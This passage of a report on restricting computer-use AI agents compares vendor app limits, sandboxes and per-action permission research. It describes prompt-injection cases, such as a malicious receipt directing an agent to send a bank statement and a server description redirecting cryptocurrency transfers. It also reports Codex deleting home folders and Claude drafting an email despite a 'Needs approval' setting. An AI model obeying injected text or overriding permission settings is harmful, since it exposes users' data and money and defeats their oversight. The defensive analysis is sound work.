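| Android virtual display | The app on that display | Yes, in that app | Little for the user, but the phone has to support it | Everything she can do in that app |

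For the Windows session, the virtual machine and the cloud desktop, the last column depends mostly on what people add after setup.

### Filing an expense claim from an emailed receipt

A hotel has emailed a woman a receipt as a PDF, and she wants her agent to claim the money through her employer's website. The task has five steps:

```
STEP                                       WHAT THE AGENT NEEDS
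1. Find the hotel's email                  her email account
2. Save the receipt                        a folder
3. Open the expense form                   her account at her employer
4. Enter the amount and attach the PDF     the form and the saved file
5. Submit the claim                        authority to submit it as her
```

If she gave the agent control of her own desktop, it would have all of this immediately. In a new agent workspace, it has only its own folder and a browser with no accounts, so it gets stuck at the first step.

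The easiest solution is to sign in to her email and her employer's website inside the workspace. The agent can then finish the claim, which needs only one receipt, but it also regains much of the authority that the workspace removed. It controls the rest of her email and could use password-reset messages to get into many of the sites she hasn't signed in to. On her employer's website, it may be able to open her payslips or change the bank account that receives her salary.

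A stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine or a Cloud PC, wouldn't help if she signed in to the same two accounts there. The agent could still do the same things, because her messages and payslips are on other companies' servers. CodeReport Global makes this point about MXC, noting that a local sandbox can keep a program away from files and network addresses but can't control what a signed-in account may change on a remote service. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which runs cloud systems. Permanent credentials let the agent work on its own but increase the risk, while human review makes it safer but less independent.

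A fake hotel bill could also carry hidden instructions to send her latest bank statement to a criminal. A network limit that allowed connections only to her email provider and employer would stop the agent from uploading the statement to the criminal's website, but the agent could still email it to him.

She can reduce the damage by doing part of the job herself. She finds the email, saves the PDF in a new folder and shares only that folder with the agent's account. She chooses "Never allow" for the six standard folders and signs in only to her employer's website. The agent still has to read the receipt, and a malicious receipt could mislead it, but it can no longer search her email or send messages from it.

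Her employer may be able to restrict the agent's access further. Some expense systems let an employee name a delegate who can prepare claims but not submit them. If the agent signed in with its own delegate account, the website could hide her payslips from it, and she would check and submit each claim herself.

| What she gives the agent | What she still does | What a malicious receipt could reach |
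| :- | :- | :- |
| Her email and employer accounts | Nothing, once she has signed in | Her email, her employer account, and sites that reset passwords by email |
| The receipt and her employer account | Finds and saves the receipt | Her employer account and the shared folder |
| The receipt and a delegate account | Finds and saves the receipt, then submits the claim | Draft claims and the shared folder |

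A delegate account also lets the website record the agent's actions separately from hers. Windows can record that the agent's account opened the browser, but if the agent signed in to the website as her, the website will record the claim as hers. Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted in Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, says the central question is "which identity an agent acts under" and what that identity can access. Microsoft plans to use Entra, its identity service for companies, to distinguish agents' actions from people's. That should help with systems that recognise Entra identities, but a hotel or airline website may offer only the customer's own account.

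The delegate account wouldn't protect her much if the agent worked on her own desktop, where it could use the browser she is already signed in to. She needs the separate desktop to keep the agent out of her other accounts, and the delegate account to limit what it can do at her employer. For a single hotel bill, setting up both would take longer than filling in the form. The setup makes more sense for someone who files claims every week, or for a company that can do it once for all its staff.

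## Do the limits built into agent products hold?

A separate desktop takes effort to set up, so many people will run an agent on their own desktop and rely on the limits its developer built in. These limits can prevent accidents and keep a prompt injection from spreading to another app. But they are weaker than limits enforced by the operating system, because the program that holds the accessibility permission has to restrict itself.

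OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to its Codex agent, distinguishes the user's choice of apps from the macOS permissions. If a user approves only Calculator in Codex, macOS 27.2 would still let Codex operate her email, and only Codex's own software stops it from doing so.

### What four products restrict

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenClaw all describe limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* covers Cowork, the part of the Claude app meant for office work, and its command-line guide covers Claude Code, its agent for programmers. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* covers the ChatGPT desktop app, which now includes Codex. For Gemini, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Google's announcement, and *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) gives a second-hand summary of Google's documentation.

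| | Gemini for Mac | Claude | Codex and ChatGPT | OpenClaw |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Approval for each app | Yes, and "Always allow" lasts across tasks | Yes, for one session in Claude Code | Yes, with an "Always allow" list and an "any app" setting | None listed |
| Off limits by default | None listed | Trading and cryptocurrency apps in Cowork | Terminal apps and Codex itself | None listed |
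| Partial access | None listed | In Claude Code, browsers are view-only, and terminals and code editors are click-only | None listed | None listed |
| Confirmation | Before key actions | Before Claude first takes over the full screen in a session | Sometimes, before sensitive or disruptive actions | When the user turns on screen control |
| Live view | Preview in the chat window | Progress in the terminal, in Claude Code | None listed | Web viewer for the desktop |
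| Stop control | Pause or stop at any time | Esc key in Claude Code | Stop or take over at any time | Stop command, or locking the Mac |
| Date | 19 and 22 November 2026 | Undated | Undated; the Codex guide predates Windows support | Undated |

According to Anthropic's guides, Cowork blocks trading apps by default, while Claude Code makes them view-only. Neither guide is dated, so a user can't tell whether the products differ or one guide is out of date.

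View-only access limits what Claude can do in a browser, but Claude still reads the page. A malicious instruction on the page could lead it to act in another app where it has full control. Click-only access has a similar gap, because one click on "Run" in a code editor can start a program.

The products also treat code editors differently. Deutscher describes Gemini using the editor Visual Studio Code to turn a picture into a small app. According to Cross, Google warns that editors are riskier because an agent could run commands or change files through them. Claude Code limits Claude to clicking in editors. OpenAI bans Codex from terminal apps, which could let it bypass its security rules, but doesn't mention editors.

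A live view helps only if the user watches it, and Gemini works in a background window so she can do other things. Gemini also backs up files during a task, but Cross reports that the backups expire within 24 hours or after a new prompt. A user who gives Gemini another job before noticing a damaged file may not be able to restore it.

OpenClaw and Codex have stop controls based on different ideas about when an agent should work. OpenClaw ends a task when the user locks her Mac, and it won't unlock the Mac to continue. Codex can work on a locked Mac. It covers every display while working and locks the Mac again if it detects someone using the keyboard or mouse.

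### Testing the limits against a reference monitor

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may access something. James Anderson set out the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It has to meet three conditions:

- It checks every access.
- Programs can't bypass it or change it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

None of the four products meets all of them.

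An agent's action in an approved app can affect an app the user hasn't approved. Anthropic gives the example of an email link that may open in Chrome when Claude clicks it. Claude's software can hide the Chrome window from the model but can't stop the link from opening. For some links, such as one that confirms a subscription, opening the page may be enough to do what the sender wanted.

App windows can also change while an agent is working. Anthropic says Claude Code hides other apps to make a stray click less likely. OpenAI tells users to cancel the task if Codex starts using the wrong window, so OpenAI evidently doesn't expect the app list to prevent every such mistake.

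Some actions don't go through the screen. Claude uses a direct connection to a service when it has one, so blocking a mail program doesn't keep Claude out of a user's email if she has connected her Gmail account. Codex likewise has separate settings for shell commands and file edits.

If a product's check fails, macOS 27.2 will still carry out the agent's click. The vendors have closed some obvious ways around their checks. Codex can't operate its own windows, where it might otherwise approve more apps for itself. It also can't sign in as an administrator or answer macOS privacy prompts. When someone presses Esc to stop Claude Code, the software intercepts the key press so that a prompt injection can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

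OpenClaw shows a confirmation dialog, with Cancel selected, before it turns on screen control or starts copying browser cookies. That should prevent accidental approvals. But OpenClaw doesn't explain what would stop an agent that already controls the screen from approving the cookie request itself.

Outsiders can't fully inspect the closed products from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to verify their checks. Some of these checks also use AI, such as the automated review of tool calls that OpenAI offers in ChatGPT and Codex, and nobody can test a language model on every screen it might see. OpenClaw's code is open, so an expert can at least read it.

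macOS would struggle with this condition too, because it is large and mostly closed. Its advantage is that it runs outside the agent, so a fault in the agent doesn't automatically disable the check.

### Where a limit sits

A product can put a limit in the model, in ordinary code that checks the model's actions, or in a separate helper program.

Anthropic trains and instructs Claude to avoid trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces. It warns that these limits "aren't absolute" and that users should still block sensitive apps. A prompt injection acts on the model, so it can directly weaken limits that depend on the model's behavior.

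Ordinary code is harder to mislead. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, the developer's program carries out the model's actions, so it can check each one first:

```
The model returns            click at (640, 410)
Which app is at that point?  Messages
Has the user approved it?    no
Result                       the program doesn't click
```

A malicious email might cause the model to try to open Messages as if the user had asked for it. This check only compares the app with the user's list, so the email's text doesn't affect it.

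A check enforced in code can contain a model's mistake, provided the user hasn't turned it off. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that users lost their files when Codex tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted their home folder instead. The affected computers had "full access" turned on, which removes the default rule that ChatGPT has to ask before it changes files outside its workspace.

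The strongest of these designs gives the macOS permission to a small helper program, and the rest of the agent can click only by sending requests to the helper. OpenClaw recommends granting the permission to a signed helper rather than to a shared runtime such as Node. *Work in desktop apps*, the guide to another Mac agent, OpenWork, tells users to approve a component called "OpenWork Computer Use".

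ChatGPT for Mac also has a separate service. In *Intel Mac*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that ChatGPT failed to start its "managed Computer Use service". The post doesn't show whether only that service holds the macOS permission, or whether it makes its own checks. A separate service adds little protection if it carries out every command it receives. It needs its own list of approved apps and must check which program sent each command.

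| What goes wrong | Limit in the model | Limit in ordinary code | Limit in a well-designed helper |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| An injected instruction | May fail | Holds for apps off the list | Holds for apps off the list |
| A bug in the main program | The model may still refuse | Fails if the bug is in the check | Holds, because the helper checks again |
| A compromised update | Can't be relied on | Fails if the update removes the check | Holds only if the update leaves the helper alone |
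| Another program contacts the helper | No protection | No protection if the check is in the main program | Holds, because the helper rejects the sender |

A compromised update is especially hard to contain. If an attacker releases a malicious version under the vendor's signature, macOS normally treats it as the same app and keeps its permission. The update may also replace the helper. If a per-app grant enforced by macOS works as Apple describes, it should still protect the apps it excludes in all four failures.

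Even without an attacker, one permission can serve several features. The user with the Intel Mac found that ChatGPT's service also supports Computer History, which helps ChatGPT recall her earlier work. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that this feature uses the Mac's accessibility functions to read text on the screen and record clicks, typing and app switches. It is off by default, and the user chooses which apps to include. But if she gave ChatGPT the permission so it could fill in a spreadsheet, macOS 27.2 wouldn't ask her again before Computer History started recording.

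### What product limits do better

A vendor has more information than the operating system about what its agent is doing, and can explain a permission request in terms of the task. When Claude Code needs permission to use Finder, the Mac's file manager, it displays a warning that Finder "can read or write any file". That warning is more informative to a user than "System & App Protection Override", Apple's name for its new setting.

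Vendors can also offer limits that macOS lacks. macOS 27.3 has no view-only setting for an app and treats a browser as a single app, while OpenAI lets companies restrict its agents to approved websites and desktop apps. On Windows, an ordinary program needs no permission to operate another, so Claude's app list may be the only such limit on the user's own desktop.

Vendors can also act quickly. ByteDance restricted its phone agent in finance apps and games within days of releasing it. Apple warned developers about AI agents in early October, but its per-app setting was still in testing two months later.

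The same flexibility makes product limits hard to depend on. OpenWork has published one guide in which the user approves an app window and another in which, beyond the macOS permissions, "there are no additional chat or window approval prompts". A vendor could remove the approval step in an update, and nothing about the change would trigger a macOS alert.

Approvals can also build up. A user who chooses "Always allow" for a different app each week will have given Gemini or Codex standing permission to use about 50 apps after a year. Claude Code's approvals end with the session, which is safer but means more prompts.

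There is little independent evidence on how well these limits work. A TechFinitive journalist let ChatGPT use any app but left its other permissions at the default level. ChatGPT operated Spotify, Adobe InDesign and the Mac App Store, and kept asking before it opened apps or changed files, to "an almost irritating level". The journalist tested ordinary tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the prompts would still appear after a prompt injection or a software fault.

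Published attack rates measure how often a model obeys a malicious instruction. They don't show whether the limits hold either, because a code check might still block the resulting click. The guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenClaw cite no outside test of their app limits.

Once macOS 27.3 is out, it will make sense to use both the agent's own app limit and the macOS one, with the same apps on both lists. If the agent's own check fails, macOS should still keep it out of unlisted apps. Neither list would stop the agent from sending the wrong email from an approved mail program, so researchers are also building systems that check individual actions.

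## Can permission be given for single actions instead of whole apps?

An operating system can enforce permission for a single action only if it can determine what the action will do, and for most clicks that requires the app developer's help. To enforce a per-app limit, macOS only has to detect which app a click lands in. But to let an agent write a draft in Mail without sending it, macOS would also have to determine what each click would do.

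### One button, three results

Suppose an agent clicks a button labelled "Continue" in a browser on three different days. The button is always at the same point on the screen, but the text higher up in the window differs:

| Text above the button | What the click does |
| :- | :- |
| "You have unsaved changes. Close this page?" | Closes a page |
| "Pay €2,400 to Northline Travel" | Sends money |
| "Delete 30,000 photos from all your devices" | Deletes the photos |

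Each time, the operating system receives the same request to press "Continue" in the browser. The accessibility tree usually includes the text above the button, but software would still have to interpret that text and work out that it applies to this button. The website's author writes the text and the label, so a dishonest author can put "Close" on a button that makes a payment. Sometimes the information needed to judge an action isn't on the screen. For example, the Delete key removes whatever the user has selected, which may have scrolled out of view.

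*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap at a lower level and proposes a security layer between agents and the operating system. Operating systems check access to files, network connections and devices, but a malicious instruction inside a tool's reply is ordinary data and breaks none of their access rules. The paper compares this to a simple firewall, which can block traffic by address but can't recognise a malicious database command inside the traffic it lets through.

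A second AI model could read the screen and judge each click, but the guardrail that did this in the OSGuard tests was right only half the time on the riskier tasks. Other researchers have tried to state explicitly what an action means, so that ordinary code can check it.

### A person's click as the grant

To avoid guessing what a button does, the operating system can provide the button itself, as Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). An app that needs a photograph would place a system-controlled camera button in its window. When the user clicks it, the system takes one picture and passes it to the app. Her click is the permission, so she sees no prompt and the app never holds a standing camera permission. The Open dialog on a Mac works on the same principle for files.

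The system has to make sure that the user sees the real button and is the one who clicks it. Apps can't draw on the button or cover any part of it. The button starts working only after it has been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds, so an app can't move it under the pointer just as the user clicks. Apps also can't generate input for other apps.

Roesner and colleagues built this into a research operating system with about 2,500 lines of code. Each event that the system sent while a user dragged an object took 0.47 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 on Windows. Their design would have prevented 36 of 44 known flaws in Chrome that involved access to the user's files, devices and data, and 25 of 26 in Firefox. Of 100 popular Android apps, only five needed permanent access to anything. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that an app shouldn't be able to use things such as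 the camera until they pressed the relevant button.

In a weaker design, the app draws its own copy and paste buttons, and the system only adds a trustworthy description beside the mouse pointer. In a study of this design with 139 participants, 61% didn't notice the description, and the misleading buttons deceived people in 87% of the attack trials. An accurate label next to a misleading "Continue" button would probably help just as little.

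One of the design's main assumptions is that input comes from the user, but an agent with accessibility permission can generate input for other apps. It could click the camera button itself, and the system would treat the click as the user's. To prevent this, the operating system would have to reject synthetic clicks on these buttons, as macOS already does on a few of its own dialogs. An agent could then fill in a payment form, but the user would have to press "Pay". The design lets apps supply their own trusted buttons, so a bank could provide this one. But the user has to be at the computer, and any action without such a button remains unprotected.

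*Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda) adapted the idea to existing desktop systems by allowing a sensitive request if it comes just after the user has clicked or typed. This timing is weak evidence of the user's intent when an agent works alongside her, because she may happen to click in her own window just as the agent makes a request. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) aimed to avoid changing the operating system.

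### Permission for a month or a flight

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to things a user would recognise, such as a month in her calendar or a particular flight. Each permission combines a resource with an action, usually read, write or create. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read her 2026 calendar includes June 2026.

AC4A can use information elsewhere on a web page to work out what a button will do. For Outlook's web calendar, a configuration file tells AC4A that the "Save" button changes a particular day and that the day is in the "Start date" field. AC4A can then compare the click with the user's permissions:

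```
The agent wants to click      "Save"
"Start date" field            29 June 2026
Access the click needs        write, 29 June 2026
Access the user has given     read, June 2026
Result                        AC4A blocks the button
```

AC4A checks the page before the agent sees it and puts a dark box over anything the agent isn't permitted to use. If the agent calls the calendar's programming interface instead of using the page, the same permissions apply.

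In a demonstration by Sharma and Grossman, an agent had to book a flight using Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. It could read the calendar for June but not July. It could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to book the specific flight, DL 1847, and then another permission to read her credit card details. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, so the demonstration shows that the checks work on chosen examples, but not how often an agent with these limits would finish its tasks.

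Someone has to write and maintain a configuration file for every website, which Sharma and Grossman consider the most significant practical limitation. They wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, so outsiders can do this work. However, a redesign of the page can break the file. The agent can also access any part of a page that the file doesn't mention. If Microsoft added a "Delete all events" button, the agent could use it until someone updated the file.

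AC4A also has no simple way to express a rule such as "pay up to $200". Permissions last until the user removes them, so a permission that lets an agent move a meeting also lets it delete another meeting on the same day. The user has to work out which permissions a task needs, or let a language model suggest them. In YOLO mode, the model grants the missing permissions itself. Sharma and Grossman call this "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves.

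### Several ways to do the same thing

A permission check on the "Save" button does little if the agent can create the same calendar event with a typed command. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol that applies one policy to actions taken through the screen, the command line, a programming interface, a script or an agent tool. It converts every request into a record with the same ten fields, including the operation, resource, recipient and quantity.

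Suppose an agent wants to share a document with a colleague. The protocol would handle the request roughly like this:

1. It converts the agent's action into a record, such as "share the budget with Maria, read-only".
2. It checks the record against the user's permissions and the agent's earlier actions.
3. It issues a ticket that the agent can use once, for this action by this route.
4. Just before sharing the document, it checks everything again, including whether the document has changed.
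5. It reports success only if the system that shares the document returns a matching receipt.

Each ticket covers only one route because the same action can have different default settings through another. For example, a sharing dialog might give Maria read-only access, while the equivalent command lets her edit. If the agent switches from the dialog to the command, it needs a new ticket. The protocol also checks earlier actions, so it can block leaks made up of steps that are each permitted.

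Zhu and Wang tested 12 kinds of action through five routes, in 1,732 scenarios. They also calculated how many scenarios simpler checks would handle correctly:

| Checks in place | Scenarios handled correctly |
| :- | :- |
| Screen actions only | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy for every route | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| Full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

The single policy failed in 292 scenarios. In 96 of them the agent switched routes, in another 96 something changed after approval, and in the remaining 100, permitted steps added up to a forbidden result. These results are weak evidence about real attacks because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so a perfect score shows that their software follows its own rules.

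The protocol's guarantees depend on nine assumptions, and the hardest to meet is that its list of routes is complete. On a Mac where the agent can type anything into Terminal, nobody could list every command that might share a document. Zhu and Wang recommend giving the agent a fixed set of commands instead, or excluding the shell from the guarantees.

The protocol also doesn't interpret pixels. It accepts a screen action only in a known format with named fields, so someone still has to specify what a "Continue" button does.

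### Functions that apps declare

An app's developer can make the meaning of an action explicit by publishing a declared function, an operation that other software calls by name without going through the app's windows. To email Maria through the screen, an agent needs at least five actions. With a suitable function, it needs one call:

```
THROUGH THE SCREEN             THROUGH A DECLARED FUNCTION

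click "New message"            sendMessage(
type "maria@example.org"         to: "maria@example.org",
type "Friday"                    subject: "Friday",
type the message                 text: "I will be ten minutes late."
click "Send"                   )
```

A call to `sendMessage` specifies both the operation and the recipient, so ordinary code can check them. A user could let the agent create drafts but not call `sendMessage`, or let it send messages only to Maria. To enforce the rule about recipients on clicks, software would have to find the "To" field, read it, and make sure nothing changed before the agent clicked "Send".

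Apple, Google and Microsoft each support declared functions:

| System | What developers publish | What can call it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| App Intents (Apple, 2022) | Actions with named inputs | Siri, Spotlight and Shortcuts, Apple's automation app |
| AppFunctions (Android 16, 2025) | Functions that Android indexes | Assistants with a special permission that ordinary apps can't normally get |
| Agent connectors (Windows, preview in 2025) | Tools that use the Model Context Protocol | Agents that find them in a Windows registry |

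The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the agent calls them.

Apple's App Intents framework lets developers require the user to confirm an action or unlock the device before the action runs. In 2024, Apple published standard definitions for more than 100 actions in 12 areas, including mail and photos, so that Siri could use similar apps in the same way. But an outside agent on a Mac can't directly call every action that Siri can. One workaround is to run a shortcut that the user has already set up.

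MCP is open to far more agents and has grown quickly. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directory PulseMCP listed about 6,000 servers in September 2025. Many servers connect to online services or developer tools instead of desktop apps, so that figure doesn't show how much everyday work agents can do through functions. A server may also cover only part of an app. For example, a photo editor might offer a function to create an album but none to retouch a face. The developer of an old billing program may never add any functions, and a company with its own assistant may not want to help a rival's assistant.

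Agents therefore still need the screen, even those that, like Claude, use it only as a last resort.

Screen access can also bypass a limit on functions. If a user refuses `sendMessage` but lets the agent control Mail's windows, the agent can click "Send". To enforce the refusal, she also has to keep the agent out of Mail's windows, for example with Apple's new per-app setting. She could then let the agent create drafts through a function and send them herself. Blocking screen access while allowing selected functions may be the most practical way to permit single actions in apps that publish the right functions.

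Limiting an agent to declared functions doesn't make its choices safe. A malicious email could still cause the model to put the wrong address in the "to" field, so a rule that names only the function is weaker than one that also limits the recipient. The developer also chooses the function's name, which may not accurately describe what the function does.

### Limits on the program behind a function

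MCP servers often run directly on the user's computer with all the permissions of the user's account, so a function described as an address lookup could also steal a file. Bühler and colleagues describe a Google Maps server whose function for looking up places secretly contacts a different internet address, where an attacker could collect data or supply malware.

The AgentBound defence adapts Android's app permissions to MCP servers. A manifest lists which of 18 general capabilities a server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then limits these capabilities to particular folders or web addresses. The server runs inside a container that blocks everything else.

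Existing servers would need manifests, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Seventeen accepted theirs, four rejected them, and the rest didn't answer or were still discussing the manifest. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on only 21 verdicts, and the true figure could be between about 60% and 92%.

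Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The automatic manifests matched 96.5% of their individual decisions, but this figure overstates their accuracy because most servers don't need most of the capabilities, and those decisions are easy to agree on. The automatic and handwritten manifests matched completely for 28 of the 48 servers.

In security tests, AgentBound stopped nine attacks that relied on files, commands or addresses outside the permitted set, including the one on the Maps server. It couldn't stop a malicious clock server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the server used only what its manifest allowed and the model would have made the transfer through another permitted tool. With AgentBound, servers took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start, and each operation took less than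 a millisecond longer on average.

### Forty clicks in three apps

Even if software could describe every action accurately, a user couldn't approve them all. Filing an expense claim might take forty clicks in Mail, a spreadsheet and a browser, with only three having a lasting effect: saving the receipt, saving the spreadsheet and submitting the claim.

| When the agent asks | Approvals for one claim | Approvals for ten similar tasks | What the user learns |
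| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Before every click | 40 | 400 | The button's label |
| Once for each app | 3 | 30 | The app's name |
| Once for the task | 1 | 10 | The goal, but not the steps |
| Before each lasting effect | 3 | 30 | The file, or the amount and recipient |

If she spent five seconds on each prompt, approving every action in ten tasks would take 33 minutes. She would learn little from most of the prompts, which would be about scrolling, opening menus and moving between fields. If the system asked only before actions with lasting effects, approval would take two and a half minutes, and she would see requests she could judge, such as "Submit a claim for €184 to your employer".

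If an agent makes forty clicks and only three are important enough to need the user's approval, software has to identify those three. If it treats a "Continue" button as harmless when clicking it sends money, the user gets no prompt. Declared functions make this easier, because a developer can mark `submitClaim` as needing confirmation and leave `readPolicy` unmarked.

She could also write rules in advance, such as "save files in this folder without asking". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three permission arrangements, using a simulated agent that goes beyond what the user requested. It measures how many of the extra actions each arrangement blocks and how much of the user's time each takes. According to the paper, if a rule tells the agent to ask, she still has to decide on every action the rule covers. The paper also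 describes Janus, a test system that turns one decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. For example, a user who lets an agent email a receipt to her accountant may not want it to send the accountant every attachment.

### How people answer permission prompts

People often approve prompts without reading or understanding them. Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the people surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied 45 Windows users and found that 69% didn't correctly use User Account Control, the system behind Windows' elevation prompts.

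People pay attention to some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, which may have taught people to ignore them. In a 2015 study by Wijesekera and colleagues, 36 people used modified Android phones and later answered questions about some of their apps' requests for access. They said they would have liked to block more than a third of those requests.

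These studies predate computer-use agents, but the problem is likely to be worse with them. A user delegates a task to save time, and every prompt uses up some of the time she saved. If the agent asks 400 times a day and only one request is dangerous, she can learn from the other 399 that clicking Allow is harmless.

Commercial agents hadn't solved this by mid-2026. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most relied on frequent prompts. The usual alternative was an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In one test, they set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. The draft was harmless, but it is worrying that the setting didn't work as its name implied. The only other choices were to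 always allow the tool or to block it. Michael and Roesner couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser used by ChatGPT's agent mode.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems proposed by researchers and developers. None combined low effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement without AI judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. They rank AC4A as one of the two closest to achieving all three aims, but it lacks a formal definition of its rules, and the code that apps supply to enforce them could use AI.

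Letting another agent answer the prompts isn't reliable either. Wang and colleagues found that the design of the screen can sway the agent's choice.

### What an operating system could enforce alone

An operating system can enforce limits on apps, files and network addresses without help from most developers, but it needs their help to limit what a button does:

| Limit | Can the operating system enforce it alone? | What the app's developer has to add |
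| :- | :- | :- |
| The agent may click only in chosen apps | Yes | Nothing |
| A tool may use only one folder and one web address | Yes | Nothing, though a list of what the tool needs helps |
| Only a person may press a system button | Yes | Nothing |
| Only a person may press an app's "Pay" button | No | A mark on the button |
| The agent may create drafts but not send them | No | Separate functions, or marks on every control that sends |
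| The agent may spend up to $200 | No | The amount, in a form that software can check |

These checks shouldn't run only in the agent's own software. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who took over that code might be able to turn off the checks.

On Android, a developer can mark a view as sensitive, and the operating system enforces the mark. A desktop system could offer a similar mark for buttons that a person must click. Developers would have to mark every way of triggering the same action, because an agent blocked from clicking "Send" might be able to use a keyboard shortcut instead.

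Apple could start with its own apps. It makes both macOS and Mail, so it could create separate permissions for reading, drafting and sending email without waiting for another company. Microsoft could do the same with Outlook on Windows. Banks also have a good reason to mark their payment buttons, but many customers pay through a website, so banks would often need help from browser makers. The browser would have to pass the website's marks to the operating system and stop malicious sites from falsely marking dangerous buttons as safe.

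Many developers would have less reason to add marks or declare functions. If an app has neither, the operating system can block the agent from the whole app, but it can't reliably let the agent in while stopping it from pressing "Delete".

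## What do tighter rules cost disabled users and other software?

A blind person needs her screen reader to work in every app, so an operating system can't narrow accessibility access for all programs without shutting her out of part of her computer. Apple and Google try to avoid this by sorting programs by purpose, letting assistive technology keep broad access and giving other software less. Someone then has to decide what counts as assistive technology, which is hard when a disabled person uses an AI agent.

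### Why a screen reader needs every app

NVDA is a free, open-source screen reader for Windows. Suppose Windows let a blind accountant limit NVDA to her spreadsheet, mail program and browser. If a colleague invited her to a call in an app she had never used, NVDA would go silent when the app opened, and she might not know that a window had appeared. To add the app to NVDA's list, she would need the system settings, which NVDA couldn't read either unless she had already included them. A sighted person whose agent was blocked from the same app could still use the app without the agent.

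NVDA users already meet a mild form of this problem. NVDA can run from a USB stick without installation, but the portable copy doesn't meet Windows' conditions for UIAccess, the flag that lets assistive programs operate administrator windows, so it can't read those windows or the prompts that ask for administrator approval. If a user starts an installer, a prompt takes over the screen and NVDA stops speaking. The user then has to turn on Narrator, Windows' built-in screen reader, or find a sighted person to help.

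Approval dialogs can cause similar trouble. Talon lets people operate a computer by voice, and many of its users have hand injuries. On a Mac, Talon can't click until it has the Accessibility permission, so someone who can't use a mouse has to grant the permission without Talon clicking for them. They can use Voice Control, which is built into macOS, or ask someone for help.

In macOS 27.3, the setup is much longer for a tool that Apple doesn't treat as assistive technology, and at the end the user has to enter their password. Dictating a password character by character is slow, and anyone nearby can hear it.

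Tsai reports that macOS sometimes handles permissions so badly that a user has to restart in Recovery mode, turn off System Integrity Protection and then approve every app again. Recovery mode doesn't load tools such as Talon, so a person who depends on one may not be able to make these repairs without help.

### Who decides what counts as assistive technology

The three large platforms use different tests:

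| System | Who judges the purpose | What the developer needs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Entitlement in macOS 27.3 | Apple | Apple's approval, on criteria it hadn't published by mid-November 2026 |
| Accessibility-tool label on Google Play | Google | Answers about the app's users and the disabilities it serves, and a short video |
| UIAccess on Windows | Nobody | A trusted signature and installation in a protected folder |

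A volunteer could probably complete Google's form in an afternoon. According to Google, the developer describes one core feature, ticks the kinds of disability the app serves, names its target users and links to a video of the app in use. Tools for people with cognitive impairments can qualify, as screen readers do. But Google also expects the app's store description to make it obvious that the app serves disabled people, which is difficult for a tool that also serves everyone else.

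A reviewer could reasonably call Talon either assistive technology or an automation tool. Some people use it because they can't type, and others because they like writing code by voice. Its users also write scripts that can automate almost anything. Talon isn't an Android app, but Apple will have to make the same judgement about programs like it.

An operating system that approves a program for its purpose also approves any code the program loads. The screen reader NVDA accepts add-ons, which are small programs that run inside it and have the same access. Blind users rely on them to make badly designed apps usable. But someone could write an add-on that sends the contents of each window to a language model and presses whichever button the model selects. Windows would register those presses as coming from NVDA.

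Open-source projects have a further problem with Apple's method, because an entitlement is part of an app's code signature. A project's official version could have the entitlement, but a volunteer who changed the code and built her own copy would have to sign that copy herself and would probably lose the entitlement. This matters to disabled people, who sometimes adapt a tool to needs its main developers don't share.

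If the tool lost the entitlement, its users could still give it full control of macOS through the longer setup. Apple's own assistive tools, VoiceOver and Voice Control, come with the Mac and need no such approval, so Apple is judging products that compete with its own. Established tools work as before for now, but new ones have to apply for the entitlement.

Disabled users have had little part in the public debate over this change. Tsai's collection of reactions to the new setting includes none from makers of assistive technology.

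### Google's retreat in 2017

Google tried a much stricter version of sorting by purpose in November 2017. It emailed developers whose Android apps used the accessibility service and told them to explain how the apps helped disabled people, remove the accessibility request, or withdraw the apps. Apps whose developers did none of these within 30 days "may be removed from Google Play", according to the email quoted by SiliconANGLE (2017).

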